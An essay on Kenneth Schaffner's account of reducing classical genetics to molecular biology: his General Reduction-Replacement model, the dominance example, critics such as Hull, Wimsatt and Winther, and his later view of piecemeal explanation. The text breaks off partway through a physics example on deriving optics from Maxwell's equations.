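# Kenneth Schaffner on partial reduction in biology, with a comparison to circuit analysis of neural networks

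## What would it take to reduce classical genetics to chemistry?

In the philosophy of science, reduction means explaining one body of knowledge by another, more basic one. The usual example is the physics of heat, where the motions of molecules explain the pressure and temperature of a gas. After James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, it seemed that biology might be reduced in a similar way. Philosophers spent the following decades debating whether it had been, and they focused mostly on genetics.

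Most of that argument started from an account of reduction by Kenneth Schaffner, an American philosopher of science born in 1939. He studied physics and philosophy at Brooklyn College, earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 1967 under the philosopher Ernest Nagel, and added a medical degree in 1986. He began by asking whether molecular biologists were turning classical genetics into a branch of chemistry, and what they would have to show to complete that reduction.

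The question is whether what geneticists know follows from what chemists know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008), the default view among biologists and philosophers is now that each organism consists of molecules and their interactions. But someone can accept that every gene is a piece of a molecule and still deny that genetic knowledge follows from chemical knowledge.

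### The two theories

Thomas Hunt Morgan and his coworkers worked out most of classical genetics between 1910 and about 1930 by breeding fruit flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* describes one cross in which they mated red-eyed females with purple-eyed males, and all the offspring had red eyes.

Their explanation had two stages. The first traced which genes the offspring inherited. Genes come in pairs, one on each of two matching chromosomes, and a parent passes on one of the pair. The mothers carried two copies of the normal version (or allele) of an eye-colour gene, written +, and the fathers carried two copies of the purple version, written pr, so every offspring received one + and one pr. The second stage went from genes to eye colour. The + allele is dominant and pr is recessive, which means that a fly with one copy of each looks just like a fly with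 two copies of +. The offspring therefore had red eyes.

Morgan's group could reason this way without knowing what a gene consists of. Molecular biologists later found that a gene is a sequence of units along a DNA molecule. The cell copies the gene when it divides and uses it as a template for RNA, which in many cases is itself a template for a protein. A change in the DNA sequence can change the protein, which sometimes changes the eye. Researchers have since traced the mutations that Morgan's group identified, including purple, to differences in DNA sequence.

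It is tempting to stop there and declare genetics reduced. Nagel's standard was a good deal higher.

### Nagel's two conditions

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel treated a theory as a set of statements, including laws, that could be written in a formal language. To reduce one theory to another is to deduce the laws of the first from the laws of the second, which he called the condition of derivability. The word "gene" is not part of the vocabulary of chemistry, and it cannot appear in the conclusion of a deduction if it is missing from the premises. The premises must therefore also include statements that link the terms of the older theory to terms of the more basic one. This is the condition of connectability, and the linking statements are called bridge principles. Schaffner called them reduction functions.

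The gas law illustrates how the two conditions work together. For N molecules in a container of volume V, mechanics alone gives pV = ⅔NE, where p is the pressure and E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. Temperature does not occur in that equation. The bridge principle kT = ⅔E connects temperature T to molecular motion through a constant k. Substituting this into the first equation gives the gas law, pV = NkT.

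For genetics, let M stand for the molecular theory, C for classical genetics and B for the bridge principles. Nagel's requirement is then

M, B ⊢ C

where the sign ⊢ means that what stands on its right follows logically from what stands on its left. Meeting the condition of connectability is necessary for this and does not suffice: one could have a link for every term and still find that the laws do not follow.

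Readers of Nagel disagree about how strong he thought the links between the two sciences must be. With a one-way link, whatever has sequence α is allele a. A two-way link adds that whatever is allele a has sequence α. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reductionism, Nagel accepts one-way links where they are sufficient. Endicott, in *Reinforcing the Three 'R's*, thinks this reading relies on only part of a footnote. In the sentence after the one people quote, Nagel adds that with only one-way links the older science will not in general be deducible.

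Schaffner took the strong view that a bridge principle states an identity, so the gene and the stretch of DNA are one thing under two descriptions. Establishing such an identity takes laboratory work. "Genes were not discovered to be DNA via the analysis of meaning," he wrote in 1976, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* quotes. Much of the later trouble comes from his further demand that the links be one to one, so that each term of the older theory picks out exactly the same things as a single molecular expression.

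### Deriving a corrected theory

One difficulty is not specific to genetics. A valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and old theories usually contain some false statements. So if M and B are true and C is partly false, C cannot be validly deduced from M and B. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend raised this objection against Nagel in the early 1960s. He also argued, more radically, that a word such as "mass" changes its meaning from one theory to the next, so there is nothing for a bridge principle to connect.

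Classical genetics contained false statements. Its laws of inheritance have exceptions, and geneticists were also mistaken about its central term, the gene, as Schaffner pointed out in 1967 in an example that Endicott retells. Until the late 1950s they typically defined the gene in three ways, which they took to be equivalent: as the smallest piece of chromosome that can mutate, as the smallest piece that can recombine with its partner chromosome, and as the piece responsible for a unit of character. But the units of mutation and recombination turned out to be shorter stretches of DNA than the unit of function, so no true account of DNA can entail that the three are the same. In the 1960s geneticists began to call these units mutons, recons and cistrons, and only the cistron corresponds roughly to Mendel's gene.

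Schaffner's answer was to stop trying to deduce C. Suppose a geneticist in the 1960s sets out to carry a reduction through on his model. She first goes over classical genetics and repairs whatever the molecular work has shown to be wrong, for instance by writing "cistron" where the old claim was about function. Call the repaired theory C′. It has to predict better than C did. Next she writes a bridge principle for every term in C′. Then she lists the initial conditions, I, which include such background assumptions as that the cell and its surroundings are normal. From all this she deduces the repaired theory:

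M, B, I ⊢ C′

In the last step, which is not a deduction, she has to show that C′ is close enough to C to count as a version of the same theory. Schaffner described the required closeness as "approximate equality, close agreement, and strong analogy". If it is that close, she may say that she has reduced classical genetics, although she has not derived any of it in its original form. C′ also gives Schaffner a reply to Feyerabend's point about meaning, since it links two theories that do not connect directly.

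In *Approaches to Reduction* (1967), Schaffner offered the scheme as a general one that yields four existing accounts of reduction, including Nagel's and Feyerabend's, as special cases. (By 1970 Nagel had also accepted that approximation was relevant, as Sahotra Sarkar's *Nagel on reduction* observes.) Ten years later Schaffner widened the scheme again to cover cases where scientists discard a theory altogether, as they did with phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, and the aether, the supposed medium of light. The new theory still has to explain the experimental results associated with the discarded one. Schaffner counted the derivation of those results as replacement and placed it at the far end of the same scale, which is why the model is called the General Reduction-Replacement model, or GRR.

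From 1967 on, Schaffner argued that molecular biologists were reducing classical genetics. He granted that nobody had completed the derivation, but held that it was possible in principle and would come in time. Looking back in 2006, he summed up this early position in the equation gene₁ = DNA₁, meaning that each gene is a particular piece of DNA.

### One worked example: dominance

With the equation, we can translate the nouns of genetics into chemistry. Words for properties and relations are harder to translate. Schaffner analyzed "dominant" in 1976, and again in his 1993 book, to show that it could be done.

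Take two alleles, a and b. An organism with two copies of a has the visible trait A, one with two copies of b has the trait B, and one with a copy of each has A. That is what a geneticist means by calling a dominant over b. Now suppose that a consists of the DNA sequence α and b of the sequence β, that a protein P brings about trait A, and that a protein Q brings about trait B. Schaffner's bridge principle then runs, in substance:

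Allele a is dominant over allele b if and only if two copies of α produce P (and so trait A), two copies of β produce Q (and so trait B), and one copy of each produces P (and so trait A).

For the flies, α is the normal sequence, β is the purple mutant's sequence, A is red eyes and B is purple eyes. On the right-hand side, the word "dominant" has been replaced by terms for sequences, proteins and chemical production. If geneticists could replace every term in the corrected theory in this way, they would have satisfied connectability.

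Critics replied that Schaffner had defined dominance for only one pair of alleles, which was much less than he thought he had done. The letters α, β, P and Q name particular sequences and proteins, so his statement does not cover a pair of alleles for the height of pea plants, which involve other sequences and proteins. A geneticist who calls both pairs cases of dominance is ascribing the same relation to both, and Schaffner set out to reduce that relation.

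If he let the letters range over any sequences and any proteins, the cases would be united by the fact that the mixed organism shows the same trait as one of the pure ones. But "trait" is a term of classical genetics, so it would need its own bridge principle. Chemistry would not unite the cases, because dominance can arise through several chemical routes. In some cases, a single working copy of a gene makes enough of an enzyme for the organism to look normal. In others, a mutant protein interferes with the normal one, making the mutant allele dominant.

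In symbols, let Sx mean that x is a case of some classical kind, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the different molecular arrangements that can make it one. The honest bridge principle is then a list:

Sx ↔ (M₁x or M₂x or … or Mᵢx)

The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed in 1974, with psychology in mind, how such lists affect laws. Suppose it is a law of the older science that every S is a T, and that T has its own list of molecular arrangements, N₁ to Nⱼ. The law then becomes "everything that is M₁ or M₂ or … or Mᵢ is N₁ or N₂ or … or Nⱼ". This statement covers many separate regularities, such as M₁ leading to N₃ and M₂ to N₁, and nothing at the molecular level unifies them. One can still write the deduction down, but its conclusion looks more like an inventory than a law. Rosenberg (1997) put the complaint about genetics in practical terms, arguing that no general statements "of manageable length"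 will link the vocabulary of the two theories.

Schaffner replied in 1976 that it is enough to specify one of the molecular arrangements, because the classical description then follows from it. That seems right for a single case. The fact that these flies have red eyes follows from the sequences, the proteins and the state of the cell. But deriving a single case is not enough to derive the theory, because Mendel's principle of segregation, that the two members of a gene pair separate when eggs or sperm form, covers all sexually reproducing organisms.

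The lactose operon is a cluster of genes that the bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses to digest milk sugar. Geneticists had completely sequenced two of these genes by the late 1970s, so if Nagel's conditions fit anything in genetics, they should fit this case. Steven Kimbrough argued in *On the Reduction of Genetics to Molecular Biology* (1979) that the conditions don't apply even here. He argued that the available reduction is what philosophers call token reduction, in which each particular gene or event is identical with a particular molecular one. Token reduction is real progress, and it is close to the literal meaning of gene₁ = DNA₁, but the laws of classical genetics do not follow from it.

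The dominance example also raises smaller worries. Winther (2009), in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, remarks that Schaffner simply assumes that the molecular basis of dominance involves nothing beyond making proteins from DNA, and that other causes in the organism will not interfere with it. Schaffner could include those other causes among the initial conditions I. But a deduction works only if the premises mention everything that makes a difference, and nobody has a molecular description of everything in and around a cell that affects an eye. David Hull, the philosopher of biology who became Schaffner's main opponent, also complained that dominance was more or less the only property for which Schaffner ever worked out a bridge principle. Since a theory has many terms, one contested bridge principle is weak evidence that the rest will be found.

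### Reduced or replaced?

Hull's doubts went beyond vocabulary. Hull (1972), in *Reduction in Genetics*, found "numerous empirical and conceptual difficulties" in the way of any systematic inference from molecular to Mendelian genetics, and by 1974 he was suggesting that molecular genetics might be replacing Mendelian genetics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reductionism credits the same objection to the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse in 1971, but Kitcher (1982) lists Ruse's work of that year among the defences of reduction, so his position is unclear. The objection doesn't depend on who made it. Schaffner's geneticist deduces C′, a theory she wrote herself with the molecular results in front of her, so Schaffner has to explain why this is a reduction of classical genetics rather than its replacement by a different theory with the same name.

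Schaffner replied that C and C′ need only be strongly analogous, and that in this case they are. Traditional genetics, he wrote in 1993, "is not radically reanalyzed" but "corrected and enriched". An opponent who shows that biologists have replaced classical genetics would refute the claim that they are reducing it, but not the GRR model, which also covers replacement. The claim of reduction therefore depends on how close an analogy must be to count as strong.

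Schaffner never specified how the corrected theory must relate to the original. Winther finds in his work no method for getting from one to the other and no measure of how far apart they may be, and Schaffner himself called the relation informal. This is a problem for a model whose main appeal was that it made reduction a matter of logic. The problem gets worse as corrections accumulate. As the philosopher William Wimsatt pointed out in 1976, each version of a theory may be strongly analogous to the one before it while the last has very little in common with the first. A long enough series of reductions, each acceptable by itself, therefore ends in a replacement, and no single step marks the change.

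Winther's second criticism is internal to the model. The corrected theory, C′, has to be close to classical genetics, or it is not a correction of it. It also has to match the molecular theory term for term, or the bridge principles fail. But classical genetics and the molecular theory differ greatly in their concepts, formal structure and history, which is why reducing one to the other would be an achievement. Winther argues that C′ cannot be close to both. Simplifying one step of the reduction therefore complicates the other. For example, if C′ keeps the breeder's broad notion of dominance, no single molecular expression matches it, but if Schaffner narrows the notion until one does, the breeder no longer recognises it.

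This seems to me the most telling thing anyone has brought against the model, with a reservation.

This is a strong criticism, but its one weakness is that it depends on conceptual distance, which Winther can measure no better than Schaffner could measure analogy. Winther acknowledges this, allows that the criticism might not apply to a few pairs of theories at a middling distance, and leaves it to Schaffner's defenders to produce the metric.

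### Explaining without deriving

In 1984, Philip Kitcher doubted that the derivation would explain anything, even if someone overcame these obstacles and produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on molecular genetics calls this the gory details objection. Each egg or sperm receives one gene from every pair because the chromosomes line up in pairs before the cell divides, and one of each pair goes to each side. Kitcher argued that anyone who has seen this under a microscope has the explanation, and that describing what the molecules do meanwhile adds nothing to it. Sarkar replies that microscopy did not fully explain how and why paired chromosomes exchange pieces, and that the molecular mechanism did. The two are addressing different questions, and both may be right. Both focus on what the molecular details explain rather than on whether one theory follows from another.

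"Reduction" can refer to two things. Theory reduction, which Nagel and Schaffner modelled, means deriving the laws of one theory from a more basic one with the help of bridge principles. Explanatory reduction means explaining a feature of a whole by its parts, without deriving one theory from another. Biologists may explain a law, a mechanism or a single fact in this way, and the explanation may draw on only a fragment of a theory. Nagel's model still has defenders, such as Foad Dizadji-Bahmani and his colleagues in *Who's afraid of Nagelian reduction?* (2010), but most philosophers of biology have moved to explanatory reduction.

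Explaining part of a trait in molecular terms requires less than deriving the trait from chemistry. A biologist disables one gene in a group of flies, and their eyes come out a different colour from those of otherwise identical flies. She can now explain part of how the normal colour arises by pointing to that gene and to what its protein does. She doesn't need a molecular description of the rest of the fly, because the rest was the same in both groups. A derivation would require a molecular description of every factor that affects the eye. Her explanation can also refer to cells and tissues without first translating them into chemistry.

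She gives up generality. Biologists want to know why dominance occurs in peas and people as well as in flies, and they cannot learn from an explanation of one fly's eye colour how many other cases work the same way.

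## Why did Schaffner call reduction peripheral while still defending it?

In 1974 Schaffner published *The Peripherality of Reductionism in the Development of Molecular Biology*, a historical study that seemed to count against his own model of reduction. He argued that biologists had arrived at some of their most important theories without following a reductionist strategy. Following his model would have meant looking for a chemical equivalent for each term of genetics and then trying to derive the laws of genetics. He nevertheless went on defending the model for about twenty years.

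### Two discoveries

Molecular biology began in the 1930s and 1940s and became an established discipline in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, so Schaffner was writing about recent events. His cases were the theory of the operon and the structure of DNA, two of the field's most celebrated results.

François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, wanted to know why *E. coli* only makes the enzyme that splits milk sugar when the sugar is present. Some mutants make it all the time. They have a defect in a gene called i, which is separate from z, the gene for the enzyme. The defect might cause the cell to make its own substitute for the sugar, which keeps enzyme production switched on. Or the normal i gene might make a substance that keeps production switched off, and the mutants lack it.

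In the late 1950s Jacob, Monod and the American biochemist Arthur Pardee settled the matter by mating bacteria. With no sugar present, donor cells with normal copies of both genes passed them to recipient cells in which both were defective. The recipients began to make the enzyme within minutes and stopped after an hour or two. With a substitute for the sugar inside them, they would have kept making it. This made sense if the new i gene was slowly filling the cell with a repressor, a substance that turns the enzyme gene off.

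The work required some chemistry to measure the enzyme, but the reasoning was much like Morgan's when he crossed two strains of flies, looked at the results, and worked out which hereditary factors must be responsible. Jacob and Monod did not know what the repressor was made of. In 1961 they suggested that it was RNA, but in 1966 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it and found that it was a protein. The wrong guess did little damage to the theory, which depended on what the repressor does. Schaffner concluded that the method behind the operon theory had been more biological than chemical.

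That is harder to say about DNA. Watson and Crick built models from chemical parts of known size and checked them against X-ray evidence from Rosalind Franklin and her colleagues, and against Erwin Chargaff's measurements of the proportions of the four bases. This was thoroughly reductionist in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls methodological reduction, the idea that biologists do best to study living things at the lowest possible level and to look for molecular causes. But Watson and Crick were not trying to derive Mendel's laws, and they didn't need a corrected version of classical genetics or bridge principles. Their discovery therefore shows that great molecular biology is possible without theory reduction, but Schaffner needs the operon to show that it is possible without chemistry.

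Two famous cases cannot show how a whole discipline works. Linus Pauling and his colleagues' 1949 work on sickle-cell anaemia, for example, was chemistry throughout. They traced the disease to an abnormal haemoglobin molecule by comparing the electrical charge of haemoglobin from patients and from healthy people. Schaffner claimed only that some important theories had arisen in other ways. He did not try to say where a more reductionist aim would make sense as a strategy, because he thought that would require a much deeper account of scientific growth than philosophers had produced.

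### A standard for finished reductions

Schaffner reconciled the history with the model by limiting what the model describes. In a paper for a 1974 symposium, published in 1976, he called it an "ideal standard for accomplished reductions" and denied that it describes the research programmes of molecular biologists. He added that a research programme based on the model would not represent the work that led to the structure of DNA or the operon theory.

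Philosophers of science had long distinguished between how scientists discover something and how they justify it. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a drawing, and the proof she later publishes is just as valid. Similarly, Schaffner could hold that M, B, I ⊢ C′ states what must be true of two theories if one reduces to the other, whatever the people who built them had in mind. Nagel had already warned that scientists could slow their own progress by attempting a reduction too early, so he can't have thought that they should always be attempting one.

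Schaffner also argued that, because molecular biologists take organisms to be nothing but chemical systems, detailed investigation of those systems will agree with the model in the long run. This is the weakest step in the 1974 paper, because agreeing that organisms consist of molecules does not settle whether the laws of genetics follow from chemistry.

### Possible in principle

Hull and Wimsatt, who contributed to the same symposium, objected that Schaffner paid too much attention to the logical form of reduction and too little to its substance, and Sarkar later made the same complaint. Schaffner himself said that nobody was carrying out the derivation. He could claim only that it was possible in principle, and his critics doubted that we could learn much about biology from such a relation.

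Wimsatt (2006) writes in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, "In principle claims in an empirical area should invite suspicion," because they reliably indicate only that nobody has done the thing in practice. He asks how anyone could establish such a claim outside logic and mathematics. A mathematician can prove that a calculation is possible without performing it because she can state exactly which basic operations she may use, but a biologist has no comparable list of the possible states of matter and no rule for picking out the ones that amount to a given trait.

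Wimsatt illustrates the problem with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's imagined library of every possible DNA sequence. The library contains the sequence of every fly with red eyes, but a reader who had only the sequences could not tell which ones were for red eyes. To group them, she would have to know about proteins, how the cell works and how its structures are arranged.

Schaffner's distinction between research and finished theories answers part of this criticism well. He agreed that biologists do not spend their time deriving theories, and had published the evidence. Wimsatt even cites the 1974 paper to support his remark that philosophers' goals for reduction, such as certainty and economy about what exists, rarely matched those of scientists. The distinction also weakens a more recent objection. Kaiser, in *Why It Is Time to Move Beyond Nagelian Reduction*, grants that Nagel's defenders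 can handle several of the old objections, but rejects the approach because it does not fit what biologists actually do. This is a strong argument against anyone who offers the model as a description of research, but Schaffner did not offer it as one.

The distinction helps less with the question of evidence. Besides setting a standard for finished reductions, Schaffner predicted that classical genetics would meet it, and he had little to support that prediction beyond one contested bridge principle. He could not simply cite the success of molecular biology, since he had just argued that some of its greatest successes came from a different kind of work.

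Gilbert and Müller-Hill's isolation of the repressor might support Schaffner indirectly, because it established that something geneticists had inferred from crosses was a particular protein. A bridge principle states this kind of identity, and biologists may keep supplying such identities without intending to reduce anything. But that would meet only the connectability condition for reduction.

Nagel had been more careful on this point. He held that asking whether one science is reducible to another is useless unless one specifies a stage in the development of both. In 1974 nobody could derive genetics from chemistry as the two then stood. Schaffner's claim was about a completed biochemistry, which nobody can inspect and which may never exist. Craver observes in *Structures of Scientific Theories* that theories in biology and medicine are often too incomplete for derivation, though biologists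 treat the gaps as a normal part of their work.

### Theories of the middle range

Schaffner later moved away from Nagel's view of a theory as a set of statements. In *Discovery and Explanation in Biology and Medicine* (1993), he adopted the semantic approach. On this approach, a theory specifies a class of idealised systems, or models, and scientists then claim that some real systems resemble them. He thought most theories in biology and medicine consist of "overlapping interlevel temporal models".

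Craver's example of what Schaffner had in mind is the clonal selection theory in immunology, which explains how the body makes large amounts of the right antibody after an infection. The body has a great variety of white blood cells, each with its own type of receptor. A foreign molecule binds to the few cells whose receptors fit it. Those cells multiply, and many of their descendants release antibodies that fit the same molecule.

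This explanation is interlevel because it refers to both molecules and cells, and temporal because it follows a sequence of events. The models are "overlapping" because no single one fits every case exactly. Immunologists work out a standard case, perhaps in one strain of mouse, and find that other cases resemble it more or less closely.

Schaffner called these "theories of the middle range" because they cover more than a single case but much less than all living things. Many hold only for certain species, and have exceptions even within those species. The best candidates for universal laws in biology also have exceptions. Some viruses, for example, have genes made of RNA instead of DNA.

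Schaffner thought biologists had more than a collection of particular facts, because a generalisation can hold for few organisms and still be reliable in the sense that the same mechanism, starting from the same conditions, will produce the same effect. For example, the operon theory predicts that a normal *E. coli* cell living on milk sugar will stop making the enzyme if we take the sugar away. Most organisms have no lactose operon, but for the cells that do, we can use the theory to predict what would happen if we intervened, which we could not do with an accidental regularity.

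If biological theories are like this, GRR is difficult to apply to them. The model requires a biological theory and a more basic chemical theory to reduce it to. The operon theory combines a sugar, a protein, several genes and the behaviour of a whole cell in one explanation, so it isn't obvious which of the two it should count as. Craver notes more generally that theories and fields in biology characteristically span several levels. Schaffner described biological theories accurately, but his description left far fewer theories that his model of reduction could readily fit.

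### Why he kept the model

In the same book Schaffner compared GRR with the causal-mechanical model, in which reducing a higher-level phenomenon means showing how lower-level mechanisms cause it. For the operon, the explanation goes roughly as follows. The repressor binds to the DNA next to the enzyme gene and stops the cell from copying that gene into RNA. When milk sugar enters, the cell turns some of it into a closely related sugar, which attaches to the repressor and makes it bind less tightly to the DNA. The cell can then make the enzyme.

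Biologists can give this explanation without deriving one theory from another, and they can fill it in a piece at a time. The explanation is also close to the way they made the discovery, since whoever finds the repressor has found part of the mechanism. Brigandt notes in *Explanation in Biology* that philosophers of biology now often study discovery and explanation together.

Schaffner accepted that the causal-mechanical model better describes reductions in progress, but he kept GRR as "a kind of systematic summary and regulatory ideal" (from his 1993 book, quoted in Faucher 2006, *What's behind a smile?*). As a summary, GRR would set out the connections that biologists have established between two theories and show where some are missing. A regulatory (more commonly, "regulative") ideal is a goal that guides inquiry even if nobody reaches it. Treating GRR as such an ideal is hard to reconcile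 with Schaffner's 1974 paper, where he argued that reduction did not guide some of the most important inquiries in the field.

Winther thinks that the ideal does guide some biologists, namely those who build mathematical theories. They may represent a network of genes as a set of switches, each with a rule such as

x₁(t+1) = x₂(t) NAND x₄(t)

which means that gene 1 will be on at the next moment unless genes 2 and 4 are both on now. Other theorists have mathematical models of how an embryo takes shape, and Winther considers some of these partially reduced to models of gene networks. In this work people really do look for derivations, so Schaffner's ideal has something to regulate. But it is a specialised part of biology, and it wasn't where he had found his examples.

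In 1976, Wimsatt suggested that Schaffner give up GRR. According to Faucher, one reason Schaffner gave for refusing was that supporters of the causal-mechanical model used the word "mechanism" without analysing it. This was a fair complaint at the time, since logicians had explained what a derivation is and nobody had done the same for a mechanism. The complaint is much weaker now, because in 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a start to a finish condition, and others have offered their own analyses.

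Schaffner also thought that the causal-mechanical model obscured where biologists need to identify something at one level with something at another. For example, geneticists first knew the repressor as whatever the i gene produces that turns the enzyme gene off, and Gilbert and Müller-Hill knew it as a protein they had isolated from cells. The mechanism explains the behaviour of the mutants only if the protein is that gene product, which is an identity claim rather than a causal one. Anyone who uses GRR has to state such identities openly, since the model requires a bridge principle for every term.

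Schaffner was right that the identities matter, and Wimsatt gives them an even larger role. If a gene is a piece of a chromosome, then whatever is true of the one is true of the other, and a biologist who learns something about chromosomes can look for its counterpart in breeding experiments. Such reasoning helped geneticists locate Mendel's factors more and more precisely, first on chromosomes, then in positions relative to one another, then at visible bands, and finally at particular sites in the DNA. They didn't have to derive one theory from another to do this. Schaffner's argument therefore gives him a good reason to keep the bridge principles but none to keep the derivation.

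## Why did he come to call sweeping reductions largely a myth?

In 1993, the year Schaffner's book appeared, the US National Institutes of Health held a workshop on the genetics of behaviour in worms and fruit flies. Schaffner became interested in behaviour through the workshop and spent much of the next ten years studying it. He had previously argued about reduction mainly from genetics as a whole and from a few famous discoveries, but now he was looking at biologists who hoped to explain how a whole animal behaves by its genes. By 2006 he was writing that reductions of one whole theory or branch of science to another are "largely a myth".

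### Genes and behaviour in a worm

The animal was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. The usual form, a hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses, and by 1986 biologists had mapped the position and connections of every neuron. The neurons are nearly the same from one worm to the next. In the laboratory the worms live on a flat layer of jelly with an even coat of bacteria, and geneticists have bred the standard strain to be as uniform as possible. For these reasons, the worm's behaviour ought to be easier to derive from its genes than any other animal's.

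Some biologists and psychologists, including Richard Lewontin and Gilbert Gottlieb, thought this was the wrong way to look at any animal. They held that a gene's contribution depends on the other genes, the cells around it and the animal's surroundings. They therefore thought it made little sense to ask how much of a behaviour comes from genes and how much from environment, and that nobody could predict the behaviour from the genes alone. Schaffner called this the developmentalist challenge. In *Genes, Behavior, and Developmental Emergentism* (1998) he set it out as eleven theses and asked how well they fit what biologists had learned about the worm.

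Schaffner summed up the research on how genes affect behaviour in worms in eight rules. Many genes contribute to a single neuron, and many neurons act together as a circuit to produce one type of behaviour. One gene also affects many neurons, and one neuron takes part in several behaviours. The other four rules are that chance events during development lead to different neural connections, that worms with different histories behave differently, that genes act on other genes, and that the environment affects which genes are active.

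Most relations between genes and behaviour in the worm are many-to-many. This is a bigger problem for Nagel's model than dominance, where one classical term matched a list of molecular arrangements. Here each behaviour depends on several genes that also affect other behaviours, so a biologist could not infer a particular behaviour from a gene, or a particular gene from a behaviour.

In *Wormwholes*, a commentary on Schaffner's article, the biologists Gilbert and Jorgensen (1998) discuss odr-10, the gene for the receptor with which the worm detects diacetyl, a compound that smells of butter. A worm without a working copy does not move towards diacetyl at all, so in one sense this gene determines the attraction. But the worm also needs genes for the proteins that carry the signal through the neuron, for the synapses between neurons and muscles, and for the muscles themselves. If any of these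 is missing, the worm won't reach the diacetyl either. Gilbert and Jorgensen compare crediting one gene to saying that one player scored the "winning" basket in a 100-point basketball game.

The effect of a gene also depends on the animal it is in. Boys who lack the gene for a certain enzyme have an uncontrollable urge to injure themselves, but mice that lack it do not. Some differences in behaviour have no genetic source. Jorgensen has a mutant strain of worms in which most lie straight and paralysed, while a fraction curl up. A single worm's offspring show the same mixture of straight and curly, even though they are genetically identical and live in the same surroundings.

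Gilbert and Jorgensen also point out that geneticists' methods favour simple results. Geneticists can track a gene only by a clear difference between worms with and without a working copy, so they look for mutants with one obvious defect and tend to discard those with complicated defects. This makes the many-to-many pattern more convincing, since biologists found it despite using methods that make it harder to find.

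Gilbert and Jorgensen conclude that behaviour is an emergent property. Biologists had nearly all of the worm's DNA sequence and its complete wiring diagram, and they could not read its behaviour from either. How much this counts against reduction depends on what "emergent" means, and Schaffner later distinguished three meanings:

- **Innocuous:** a list of parts does not tell us what the whole will do until we add how they are connected. A resistor, a capacitor, a coil and a power source make an oscillator only if someone wires them correctly.
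- **Strong:** even complete information about the parts and their connections would never explain the whole. Schaffner thought that this amounted to believing in two basic substances, as Descartes did with mind and matter.
- **Pragmatic:** scientists cannot yet work out the whole from the parts, and may not be able to for many years.

The worm is evidence for the pragmatic meaning but not for the strong one. A diagram of which neurons connect to which leaves out much of what each connection does, so we should not expect the behaviour to follow from it. Schaffner also cites work by the neuroscientist Shawn Lockery, who used neural theory to compute a path for a moving worm that matched the one observed in the laboratory. The explanation soon became extraordinarily complicated, but it still explained the whole by its parts.

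Gilbert and Jorgensen agreed with Schaffner that research on the worm would reveal necessary conditions, the parts without which a behaviour cannot occur. They doubted that it would reveal the complete set, or the relative contribution of each gene.

### The two theses of 2006

Schaffner drew the general lesson in *Reduction: the Cheshire cat problem and a return to roots* (2006), which he had first presented at a workshop in Paris in 2003. The Cheshire cat, in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, fades away until only its grin remains. Schaffner argued that the supposed reductions of whole theories or branches of science fade in much the same way when we look at them closely, though a few survive in physics under special conditions. He argued that they leave behind fragmentary explanations of particular phenomena, which are very important and sometimes worth a Nobel prize. He called the reduction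 of a whole science "sweeping" and the piecemeal sort "creeping".

His argument for the first thesis starts from two requirements for a sweeping reduction. Scientists must be able to state each of the two sciences as a small number of principles or laws, and they need simple connections between the two sciences. For example, when physicists discovered that light is an electromagnetic wave, they could say that the quantity that vibrates in light is the electric field. This connection was far from obvious, but it can be stated briefly and applies to light in general.

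Molecular genetics and neuroscience do not meet either requirement. Schaffner thought this was because organisms evolved by reusing whatever bits of mechanism were available, so they resemble the roundabout machines in Rube Goldberg's cartoons. Such a machine may work well, but we should not expect a few simple laws to describe it. He added that this was not necessarily obvious in the years after Watson and Crick, when he made his own prediction about genetics.

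He also thought that he and his opponents had misdescribed classical genetics by treating it as a science at one level, with chemistry beneath it. Mendel explained the forms of whole plants by factors inside their pollen and egg cells, so his theory already mixed levels. The molecular explanation of his laws mixes them too, since it refers to cells and chromosomes as well as to DNA and enzymes. It is also incomplete, because as far as Schaffner knew, nobody could account for all the visible traits of Mendel's pea plants in molecular terms.

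For the second thesis he used Eric Kandel's research on the sea snail *Aplysia*, for which Kandel shared a Nobel Prize in 2000. The snail pulls in its gill when touched, and does so more strongly after a shock to the tail. Kandel and his colleagues traced the stronger response to the synapses between sensory and motor neurons. The shock causes other neurons to release serotonin, which starts a chain of chemical signals inside the sensory neuron. The sensory neuron then releases more transmitter each time it fires, so the motor neuron responds more strongly.

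This was a major discovery about how animals learn, but the explanation is partial in several ways. It accounts for some simple kinds of learning in the snail but not for its other behaviours, such as mating, which involves several partners and for which Schaffner had never seen a molecular diagram. It covers only part of the nervous system. It also refers to organs, cells, receptors and ions together, so it is not purely chemical.

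Schaffner preferred to call such results explanations, because "reduction" carried too many assumptions from the old models. The 2006 paper gives three conditions for an explanation to be reductive. It must appeal to parts of the organism, it must explain some larger-scale property or outcome, and there must be statements that connect the description of the parts to the description of that property or outcome. Some of these statements report causes, while others, in critical cases, report identities. The third condition is Nagel's connectability, but Schaffner no longer requires derivability.

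### Physics as the best case

"I did not always think that the first thesis was true," Schaffner wrote, adding that he had been particularly confident about physics. When he was a student in the 1950s and 1960s, physics departments taught optics as a separate course, but everyone knew that light was an electromagnetic wave and that James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism could explain the laws of optics. It looked like a sweeping reduction that physicists had carried out.

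He returned to this case at length in *Ernest Nagel and Reduction* (2012). The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld had lectured on the whole of physics in the 1930s and published the lectures as six textbooks. The third volume covers electrodynamics, and the fourth develops optics from that theory. Scientists seldom write out a reduction in full, so these two books are an unusually good test case.

The central derivation is short. In a uniform transparent material with no electric charges or currents, two of Maxwell's equations are

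∇ × E = −μ ∂H/∂t  and  ∇ × H = ε ∂E/∂t

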